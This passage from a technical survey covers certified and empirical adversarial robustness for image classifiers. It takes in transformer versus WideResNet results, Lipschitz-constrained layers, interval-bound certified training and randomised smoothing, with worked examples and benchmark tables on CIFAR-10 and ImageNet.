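On CIFAR-10, the best transformer on RobustBench is an XCiT with 57.58% robust accuracy, far behind the leading WideResNets. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, attributed this gap to overfitting on too little data. They trained a ViT-B/2 transformer, with 2 × 2 pixel patches, on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy against a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.85% with real images alone to 73.77% when 90% of the images were generated.

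That 17-point gain does not show that transformers need additional data more than other networks do. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a WideResNet's final robust accuracy was 19 points higher with 50 million generated images, though the attack and the length of training differed.

In the most closely matched comparison, the transformer did slightly better. After 2,000 epochs (rounds of training) with 50 million generated images, ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% under AutoAttack and WideResNet-70-16 scored 70.69%. The transformer has about a third as many parameters and needs 44% less computation per image. It also used a different optimiser, but switching a smaller WideResNet to that optimiser added only 0.11 points. With a less favourable β, the transformer would have scored 70.98%, so most of its 0.6-point lead may come from tuning.

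A larger transformer, ViT-L/2, reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. The second result is higher than the leading WideResNet's 73.71%. However, the April 2026 leaderboard doesn't include this transformer, and Wu, Song and colleagues did not train a WideResNet for 10,000 epochs.

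## Can the layers be constrained so that robustness is guaranteed?

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack would fail. A proof becomes possible if the designer limits how much each layer can magnify a change in its input, because a limit on every layer implies a limit on the whole network.

### How sensitivity multiplies

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. If a layer's constant is 2, two inputs a distance s apart produce outputs at most 2s apart, and a second such layer produces outputs at most 4s apart. Ten of these layers can magnify a change by a factor of up to 2^10 = 1,024, whereas ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot magnify it at all.

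For a layer that computes ReLU(Wx + b), the Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of W, which is the largest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. The bias b cancels in the difference between two values of Wx + b, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues calculated such bounds for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier with eight layers of weights. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11 per layer, and their product is about 790,000. The researchers suggested penalizing each layer's bound during training, because a small enough overall bound would rule out adversarial examples.

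For ordinary networks, the product of the layers' norms is usually far above the true Lipschitz constant, because multiplying the norms assumes that every layer stretches a change in the same direction. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

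Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, found that the product for a small, ordinarily trained network was about 40 times their estimate of its true constant. With the true constant, the guaranteed radius would have been within a factor of about 2 of the smallest adversarial perturbation they found. But computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so guarantees for large networks have to use the product.

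Training can make the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants a much tighter bound on the network's slope. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) included this bound in the training objective. The steepest slopes it then found near the data were 6% to 35% of the bound, compared with nearly 0% for ordinary networks.

### From a margin to a guarantee

Let F(x) be the vector of class scores, and suppose that F is L-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm. A perturbation δ then moves this vector by at most L‖δ‖. The margin shrinks fastest when the correct score falls and a rival score rises by the same amount. If the vector moves a distance s in this way, each of the two scores changes by s/√2, and the margin shrinks by 2s/√2 = √2·s. No perturbation shorter than

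margin / (√2·L)

can therefore change the prediction. With a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, this radius is 0.354. The usual test radius for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 36/255, or 0.141, for which a margin of 0.2 is enough. The check needs only the scores from a single pass through the network.

A radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, is less than a third of the usual ℓ2 attack budget of 0.5. It covers changing one colour value by 36 levels, or 1,296 of the image's 3,072 values by one level each. Changing all 3,072 by one level falls outside the radius, because that change has an ℓ2 length of 0.217.

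A large margin guarantees little robustness if L is large. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these networks, compares two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer ResNet had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network, whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1, had a margin of only 0.34 but a guaranteed radius of about 0.24.

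### Layers that cannot lengthen a change

The simplest way to get L = 1 is to divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but this controls only the direction that the matrix stretches most. If the matrix shrinks the other directions, a deep network may lose most of the differences between images. Many designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length.

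Cisse and colleagues' Parseval networks of 2017 approached orthogonality through a penalty, (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖², which is zero only when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues show that, with a suitable step size, one gradient step on this penalty replaces W with

W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)).

This changes each singular value σ of W (a factor by which W stretches or shrinks its input) to 1.5σ − 0.5σ³. Starting at 0.5, successive steps give 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. In practice, only a few steps are feasible after each weight update, and the classification loss then moves the weights away from orthogonality again. The layers therefore end up only close to orthogonal, and small deviations multiply across a deep network. If ten layers each have a norm of 1.05, the product of their norms is 1.63.

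Later methods make the matrix orthogonal by construction. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts it into the weights. Both of the following formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ:

- Trockman and Kolter (2021) used the Cayley transform, (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. If A has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), for example, the result is a rotation by 90 degrees. For convolutional layers, they applied the formula separately at each frequency after a Fourier transform.
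- Singla and Feizi (2021) used the matrix exponential, I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. For convolutions, the network computes the first several terms for every image, so classification takes longer as the number of terms grows.

Residual blocks need a different solution. If g has a Lipschitz constant of 1, then z + g(z) can have a constant of 2, so ten ordinary blocks could again magnify a change 1,024 times. Araujo and colleagues (2023) used blocks of the form

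x − 2W D⁻¹ ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where D is a diagonal matrix, computed from W, that keeps the block's constant at or below 1. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, the block computes x − 2·ReLU(x). Its slope is 1 for negative x and −1 for positive x, so it bends the function without making it steeper. In the same year, Kai Hu and others introduced LiResNet, which instead estimates each block's constant during training and penalizes the product.

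All of these methods add computation to training. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, reduced this computation enough to train networks with up to 2 billion parameters. They start with orthogonal matrices and multiply each one by a small rotation at every update. Because the rotations are small, a few terms of the matrix exponential's series are usually enough to compute them. Once per epoch, they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

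LipNeXt also removes convolutions. The LipNeXt paper proves that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it simply shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Each LipNeXt block therefore mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them by one pixel, and reverses the mixing. The block then applies a second orthogonal matrix and an activation function that takes the absolute value of some channels.

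### Why ReLU loses expressiveness

An ordinary ReLU network can compute the absolute value as |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a norm of √2, so the product of the norms is 2, although |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1. If both layers are scaled down to a norm of 1, the network computes |x|/2 instead.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proved that no ReLU network whose layers all have a spectral norm of at most 1 can represent |x|, however deep or wide it is. The slope of |x| is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Since no layer can lengthen the gradient during backpropagation, every layer has to preserve the gradient's length exactly. A ReLU layer does this only if all the units that affect the output are switched on, which makes the network linear.

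Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation function that divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)). It only reorders values, so it preserves the gradient's length, but the order depends on the input, so the network is still nonlinear. It can represent |x| in three steps:

1. The first layer computes (x, −x)/√2.
2. GroupSort turns this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
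3. The last layer subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

Both layers have a norm of exactly 1.

Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, on a bounded region, as closely as desired. The key step is to run two networks side by side and sort their outputs, which gives the maximum and minimum of the two functions and can be repeated to build a complicated function from simple ones. But the proof limits the sum of the absolute weights in each row of the later matrices, not their spectral norm, which most image classifiers of this kind limit. Placing two matrices side by side can raise the spectral norm above 1, so Anil and colleagues left open whether the result also holds for that norm.

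The loss of expressiveness was large in their experiments. They trained networks to approximate cone-shaped functions of 128 inputs, where the best possible objective value was 1. A three-layer ReLU network reached 0.51, GroupSort with groups of two reached 0.87, and sorting the whole layer reached 1.00. On MNIST, a ReLU network allowed a Lipschitz constant of up to 10 reached only about 8, and up to a tenth of its units were always on and so contributed no nonlinearity.

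For networks trained without constraints, GroupSort makes the layer bound more accurate but not exact. *ExLipBaB* (2026) trained small networks on |x| and computed their true Lipschitz constants. The layer bound overestimated the constant by almost 200% on average for ReLU and by 60% for GroupSort.

Some architectures can use ReLU without this problem. The residual block in the example above computes x − 2·ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. According to Brau and colleagues, *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output. The general question remains open for functions with several outputs, such as a set of class scores.

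### How the loss sets the trade-off

A limit on the Lipschitz constant does not by itself restrict which images a classifier can tell apart. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, point out that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any of its predictions. Its true robustness also stays the same. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels.

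The low accuracy of many earlier 1-Lipschitz networks was partly due to the loss function. Suppose the margin in a two-class problem is 0.5. The correct class then gets a probability of only 0.62, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.47 even though the answer is right. Training therefore continues to enlarge such margins, which sometimes reduces accuracy on difficult images. If the loss first multiplies the scores by a factor τ = 10, the probability becomes 0.993 and the loss 0.007, so training concentrates on the remaining mistakes.

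Raising τ therefore shifts training from favouring wide margins to favouring clean accuracy. With a suitable τ, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. As τ approaches zero, training maximizes the average margin, with misclassified examples counted as negative margins. Béthune and colleagues proved that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, the resulting classifier is wrong almost half the time.

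Multiplying the scores by τ has the same effect as allowing a Lipschitz constant of τ. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, trained one CIFAR-10 architecture with several fixed constants:

| Lipschitz constant L | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy at 36/255 | AutoAttack accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
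| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |

Tightening the constraint from 4 to 1 lowered every figure, because the network made too many mistakes on unaltered images. Loosening it raised clean accuracy but reduced the guarantees much faster than the measured robustness. At L = 128, AutoAttack failed on about a third of the images at a budget more than three times the certified radius, so the certificate probably doesn't cover most of this network's robustness. An adversarially trained ResNet in the same comparison had 87.0% accuracy on clean images and 61.9% under AutoAttack. None of the constrained networks did as well under attack, but the ResNet has no guarantee.

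Training can also target a particular radius, c. Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2·L·c to the score of every wrong class during training, so the correct class's score has to exceed the others by that amount, which is the margin that guarantees the radius. If c is too large, the best solution is a network that gives the same scores for every image, the same failure that Mądry and colleagues saw when they adversarially trained small networks.

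### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Hu and colleagues collected the following results for CIFAR-10, without additional images. The last column uses a radius three times as large.

| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley transform | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| Matrix exponential | 2021 | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 36.0% |
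| Araujo's residual layers | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |

BRONet, from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), builds its orthogonal matrices from reflections. Its loss gives less weight to images that already have a large margin.

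Images from a diffusion model helped as much here as in adversarial training, raising the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2% at the smaller radius and from 43.3% to 54.9% at the larger one. A version with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255, the best result in the comparison. Seven older constructions trained with generated images had certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at this radius, a narrow range. The method of enforcing the constraint therefore seems to matter less than the data and the rest of the training recipe.

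On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet with generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
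| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

LipNeXt's advantage is clearest at the larger radius. At 36/255, the 2-billion-parameter network was only half a point ahead of a BRONet with less than a twentieth of the parameters, though the BRONet was trained with generated images. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, width helped more than depth. Quadrupling the width of a 32-layer LipNeXt raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%, while quadrupling the depth of another from 32 to 128 layers raised it only from 26.2% to 26.8%.

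These guarantees still fall well short of the robustness that attacks measure. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained network kept 84.86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5, while the best LipNeXt has a certified accuracy of 55.8% at a smaller budget of 108/255 (about 0.42). Attacks give an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy and certification gives a lower bound, so these figures do not show which network is more robust.

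Robustness to ℓ∞ attacks is much weaker. BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy when an attack could change each input value by up to 2/255, but only 21.0% at 8/255, where the leading adversarially trained networks exceed 70%. The ℓ2 certificate guarantees little against such attacks, because changing every value by 8/255 moves the input an ℓ2 distance of about 12 times the usual certified radius. Other methods, including interval bounds, certify ℓ∞ robustness directly.

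The BRONet paper attributes the small margins of Lipschitz networks to limited capacity. Evidence from CIFAR-10 suggests that this is not the main cause. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz networks fitted the training images robustly, and adding generated images improved LipNeXt without any change in its size. Hu and colleagues also found that enlarging LipNeXt without additional images eventually reduced its certified accuracy, which they attributed to robust overfitting. On ImageNet, however, doubling the parameters improved both clean and certified accuracy, so size may still limit the results there.

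Standard transformers do not fit this approach. Attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input, so its output can change ever faster as the input grows, just as the slope of x² has no upper limit. Replacing the product with a squared distance gives a finite Lipschitz constant, but the bound on that constant grows with sequence length. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with Lipschitz certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

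### Rounding errors

The certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) demonstrates the problem with a network that multiplies its input by a tiny positive number for one class and a tiny negative number for the other. A published certifier rounded the network's Lipschitz constant down to zero, which implies that no perturbation could change the prediction, but an input of zero lies exactly on the boundary between the classes. The paper's replacement certifier uses exact fractions and comes with a machine-checked proof.

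The power method, a common way to estimate spectral norms, causes a similar problem. It repeatedly applies a matrix to a vector and measures how much the vector grows. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, so stopping early gives too small a value for L and therefore too large a radius. Other algorithms approach the norm from above and avoid this error.

Even with the correct L, rounding inside the network can invalidate a certificate. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) found counterexamples to certificates from a formally verified certifier that used exact arithmetic. An attacker who chose the weights could obtain false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The paper presents a certifier that accounts for rounding in both the network and its own calculations, and tests it on networks with fully connected layers.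 LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format to save computation, so its guarantees also depend on how accurately the computer keeps its matrices orthogonal.

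## Can training optimise a proven bound instead of an attack?

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst perturbation that an attack finds, which may not be the worst one that exists. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that a small network classified correctly after 200 steps of PGD with 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a 2.

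Certified training replaces the attack with a computed upper bound on the loss across the whole permitted region. If that bound is small, the worst-case loss is small too, whatever attacks people invent later. Lipschitz layers provide such guarantees mainly for ℓ2 perturbations, while most certified training concerns ℓ∞ perturbations.

### Passing an interval through a network

The simplest of these calculations is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. Each input x starts with the range from x − ε to x + ε. A layer with weights W and biases b then turns ranges with centres μ and radii r into ranges with

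centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is W without its minus signs. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the ends of the new range.

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and the attacker can change each by up to 0.1. Two hidden units compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the margin is the first unit's output minus the second's, minus 0.5.

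| Value | Centre | Radius | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 to 1.1 | 0.7 to 1.1 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 |

The lowest margin these ranges allow is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so IBP cannot certify the prediction. The true lowest margin is 0.1, so no permitted change alters the prediction. A margin of −0.1 would require x₁ to be 0.4 in the first unit and 0.6 in the second. IBP allows this because it does not track that both units depend on the same input. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a simpler example. x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1.

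These errors multiply with depth. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers multiply the radius by 10 to 100. In an ordinary network, the ranges soon become too wide to prove anything.

### Training on the bound

Training can change the network until its interval bounds are tight. Gowal and colleagues assume the worst scores that the bounds allow, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. They compute the cross-entropy loss on these scores and add the ordinary loss on the clean image. The bounds are very loose early in training, so ε starts at 0 and rises gradually, while the weight on the clean loss falls from 1 to 0.5.

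The calculation takes about as much computation as two passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, an epoch took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP and 8.5 seconds with seven-step adversarial training.

Gowal and colleagues certified an accuracy of 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 49.49%. They used an exact solver with a time limit for each image, but interval bounds alone certified 31.56%, so the network had learned weights for which this crude calculation was almost exact.

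Müller and colleagues counted the ReLUs that could be either on or off within the permitted region at 2/255. These made up 1.2% of the ReLUs in a network trained with IBP and 65.5% in one trained with PGD, though loose interval bounds inflate the second figure. In the IBP network, 73% of the ReLUs were off throughout the region, so they output zero for every permitted input, like the flat part of the thresholding function φ.

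### Adding linear bounds

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, combined IBP with a tighter method called CROWN, which encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. If the value z entering a ReLU can range from l < 0 to u > 0, the upper line is

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For the second hidden unit in the example, l = −0.1 and u = 0.3, so the line is 0.75z + 0.075. Because this is a formula and not just a range, the inputs can partly cancel:

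margin ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − 0.75(x₁ − x₂) − 0.075 − 0.5 = 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.575.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.05. That is positive, so the linear bound certifies a prediction that IBP could not.

Computing linear bounds for every layer is slow and takes a lot of memory. The combined method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and works backwards with linear bounds only from the class scores. For large budgets, it relies on the linear bounds early in training and gradually switches to interval bounds. Zhang and colleagues compared it with their own runs of IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

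| Weight on the clean loss | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | CROWN-IBP, clean | CROWN-IBP, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 throughout | 40.59% | 28.78% | 45.98% | 33.06% |
| Falls from 1 to 0 | 41.57% | 29.19% | 44.73% | 32.24% |
| Falls from 1 to 0.5 | 50.99% | 27.32% | 54.53% | 30.45% |

IBP's certified accuracy here is lower than the 32.04% Gowal and colleagues published. They told Zhang and colleagues that their result required an additional adversarial training loss and was 27.09% without it.

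The small CROWN-IBP network on RobustBench has 44.73% clean accuracy, and its certified accuracy almost equals its accuracy under AutoAttack. A better verifier could therefore barely raise its certified accuracy, which is low because training sacrificed a great deal of accuracy to make the bounds tight.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter bounds were worse for training, even though they certify more images on a given network. They measured the tightness of five kinds of bound on an ordinarily trained MNIST network, then used each kind to train and certify new networks. The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

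| Bound | Tightness | Continuous in the weights | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST | Certified, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to intervals | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

They also proved that if one bound is always tighter than another, the best weights for the tighter bound certify at least as many images as the best weights for the looser one. The tighter bound's worse results must therefore come from gradient descent failing to find those weights, which Jovanović and colleagues attribute to two properties of the bounds.

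One difficulty is that the bound can jump when a weight changes slightly. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(x + w), where x ranges from −1 to 1 and w is a weight that training adjusts. The output can never be below 0. For its lower line, CROWN uses 0 if the range of x + w extends at least as far below zero as above it, and x + w otherwise. At w = 0 the lower bound on the output is 0, but at w = 0.01 it is −0.99. The gradient at w = 0 does not reflect this drop.

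The other is sensitivity, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. When the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear. The bounds from DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials, whose degree can reach 60,000 in a network with three weight layers of 100 units each. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

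Every bound that did worse than IBP has at least one of these flaws, but Jovanović and colleagues could not separate their effects. When they modified the bounds to remove one flaw at a time, another property often got worse, and no modified version outperformed IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts the same explanation but smooths the loss instead, so that gradient descent can use tighter bounds.

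### Combining bounds with attacks

IBP exaggerates the worst case, so training on it restricts the network more than robustness requires. Müller and colleagues reduced the exaggeration with a method called SABR. It runs PGD to find an adversarial example, then passes a small box around that point through the network instead of the whole permitted region. The box's radius is a fraction λ of the budget. With λ = 0.05 and a budget of 2 levels, each colour value in the box can vary by a tenth of a level either way. Setting λ to 1 gives IBP, and as λ approaches 0 the method becomes adversarial training.

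The loss on a small box is not an upper limit on the true worst-case loss, so SABR does not prove robustness during training. A stronger verifier tries to prove it afterwards. Where its bounds are inconclusive, the verifier splits an undecided ReLU into separate "on" and "off" cases, repeating until it reaches an answer or runs out of time. This is practical because SABR training leaves few ReLUs undecided (3.7% at 2/255).

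An even simpler combination also works. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, trained on

(1 − α) · (loss under attack) + α · (loss from interval bounds).

The best α was about 0.5 for a budget of 8/255 but below 0.01 for 2/255. The table gives their results for this loss, called MTL-IBP, and for three earlier methods on CIFAR-10:

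| Method | Year | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP with better initialisation | 2021 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |
| SABR | 2022 | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| SortNet | 2022 | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| MTL-IBP | 2023 | 80.11% | 63.24% | 53.35% | 35.44% |

At the small budget, adding attacks raised certified accuracy by about 10 points and clean accuracy by 13. At 8/255, they raised clean accuracy by 4 points but certified accuracy by only half a point. SortNet, which did best at the larger budget, is an architecture with ℓ∞ robustness built into its layers. De Palma and colleagues tuned their settings on the test images, as is common in this field, so their figures are probably a little too high.

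They also tested the common assumption that a training loss closer to the true worst case gives a better network. Finding the exact worst case takes too much computation, so they used a strong verifier's estimate instead. The closest approximations did not produce the best networks. The loss that produced the best network was higher than the verifier's estimate at 2/255 and lower at 8/255.

On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, a related loss raised certified accuracy at 1/255 from the original IBP's 6.13% to 13.30%, and clean accuracy from 15.96% to 22.73%. The basic calculation has not changed since then. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes IBP as the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training methods.

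### What interval bounds can prove in principle

These modest results could reflect a limit on what interval bounds can prove about any network, or just a failure of training. Baader and colleagues proved that suitable networks exist. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within δ of the function's minimum and maximum on every box of inputs in that region.

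Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different interval bounds. The thresholding function φ(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5) equals 1 for every pixel value from 0.75 to 1. But over that range, the first ReLU goes from 1 to 1.5 and the second from 0 to 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives 0.5 to 1.5 for the difference. The same function can be composed from two layers:

φ(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(2x − 0.5)).

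Here the inner ReLU again goes from 1 to 1.5, but the outer one receives values from −0.5 to 0 and outputs 0. The interval bound on φ is exactly 1.

Baader and colleagues do not give a training method or say how large the network must be. Their construction places a grid over the input space, and a grid with just three positions for each number in a CIFAR-10 image has about 10^1,466 points.

Two years later, Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a result that seems to contradict this one. In their example, three points lie on a line at −2, 0 and 2. The middle point has the label +1 and the outer two have the label −1. A classifier that changes label at the midpoints, −1 and 1, is robust at every radius below 1. But no single ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, has interval bounds that prove robustness at all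 those radii.

The proof works by contradiction. If such a network existed, its output would be positive everywhere between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1 and at 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a ReLU network has the same output at two points, some interval strictly between them has bounds that include that output. So for some radius below 1 around the middle point, the bounds include 0 and the certificate fails.

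The two theorems are compatible because Baader's theorem allows a different network for each radius. For a radius of 0.99, take a function that equals +1 within 0.99 of the middle point and −1 within 0.99 of the outer points, and changes steeply in between. By Baader's theorem with δ = 0.5, some network has interval bounds with the correct sign in all three regions. For every radius below 1, the same argument gives a network that interval bounds can certify, but no single network works for all these radii.

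Mirman and colleagues present their theorem as an explanation for low certified accuracy in practice. That claim seems too strong, because the theorem only rules out certificates that extend to the midpoint between classes. On CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between training images of different classes is about 27 levels, while the standard budget is 8.

Mirman and colleagues' theorem about networks with one hidden layer is more restrictive. It concerns points spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating labels. For a radius α of at most 1, interval bounds cannot certify any network with one hidden layer on 2/α + 5 or more points, with 2/α rounded up. At α = 0.3, that is 12 points. Networks with one hidden layer can classify these points robustly, but proving robustness with interval bounds can require composing at least two hidden layers. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier proof that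 two are enough to approximate functions with tight interval bounds.

### Randomised smoothing

Bound propagation depends on the details of each layer, and *Position* (2025) notes that until very recently it worked with only a few kinds of architecture. Randomised smoothing works with any classifier because it doesn't depend on the classifier's internal structure. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) builds a new classifier g from a classifier f. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value and chooses the class that f is most likely to give the noisy image.

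Let p_A be the probability of the most likely class and p_B that of the runner-up. No perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change g's prediction. Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

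The formula holds because a small perturbation only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy images, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. Cohen and colleagues proved that the worst possible f is a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation. For that classifier, a perturbation of length s in the example lowers the probability of the top class to Φ(1.28 − s/0.5). The probability is 0.75 at s = 0.3 and 0.5 at s = 0.64, where the prediction can change. Since this worst case is possible, the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger radius.

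The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of about 28, or 43 times the radius in the example. The classifier f has to recognise objects through all of this noise, which lowers accuracy on clean images. For ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues chose the best σ for each radius:

| ℓ2 radius | σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
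|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt of 2026 certifies only 22.4%, but its certificate needs just one pass through the network. Smoothing has to estimate p_A from many noisy copies of the image, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. Its guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

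Large radii also require many samples. If f assigns the same class to all 1,000 noisy copies, p_A is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a radius of 1.23 at σ = 0.5. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is only 1.9. According to Müller and colleagues, running time increases about a hundredfold.

A diffusion model can remove much of the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) combined an existing diffusion model with smoothing. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and classifier together serve as the base classifier f. As *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes it, the procedure first finds the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, using σ² = (1 − α)/α, which gives α = 0.8 for σ = 0.5. It then multiplies the noisy image by √α, about 0.89, and passes the result through the denoiser and then the classifier.

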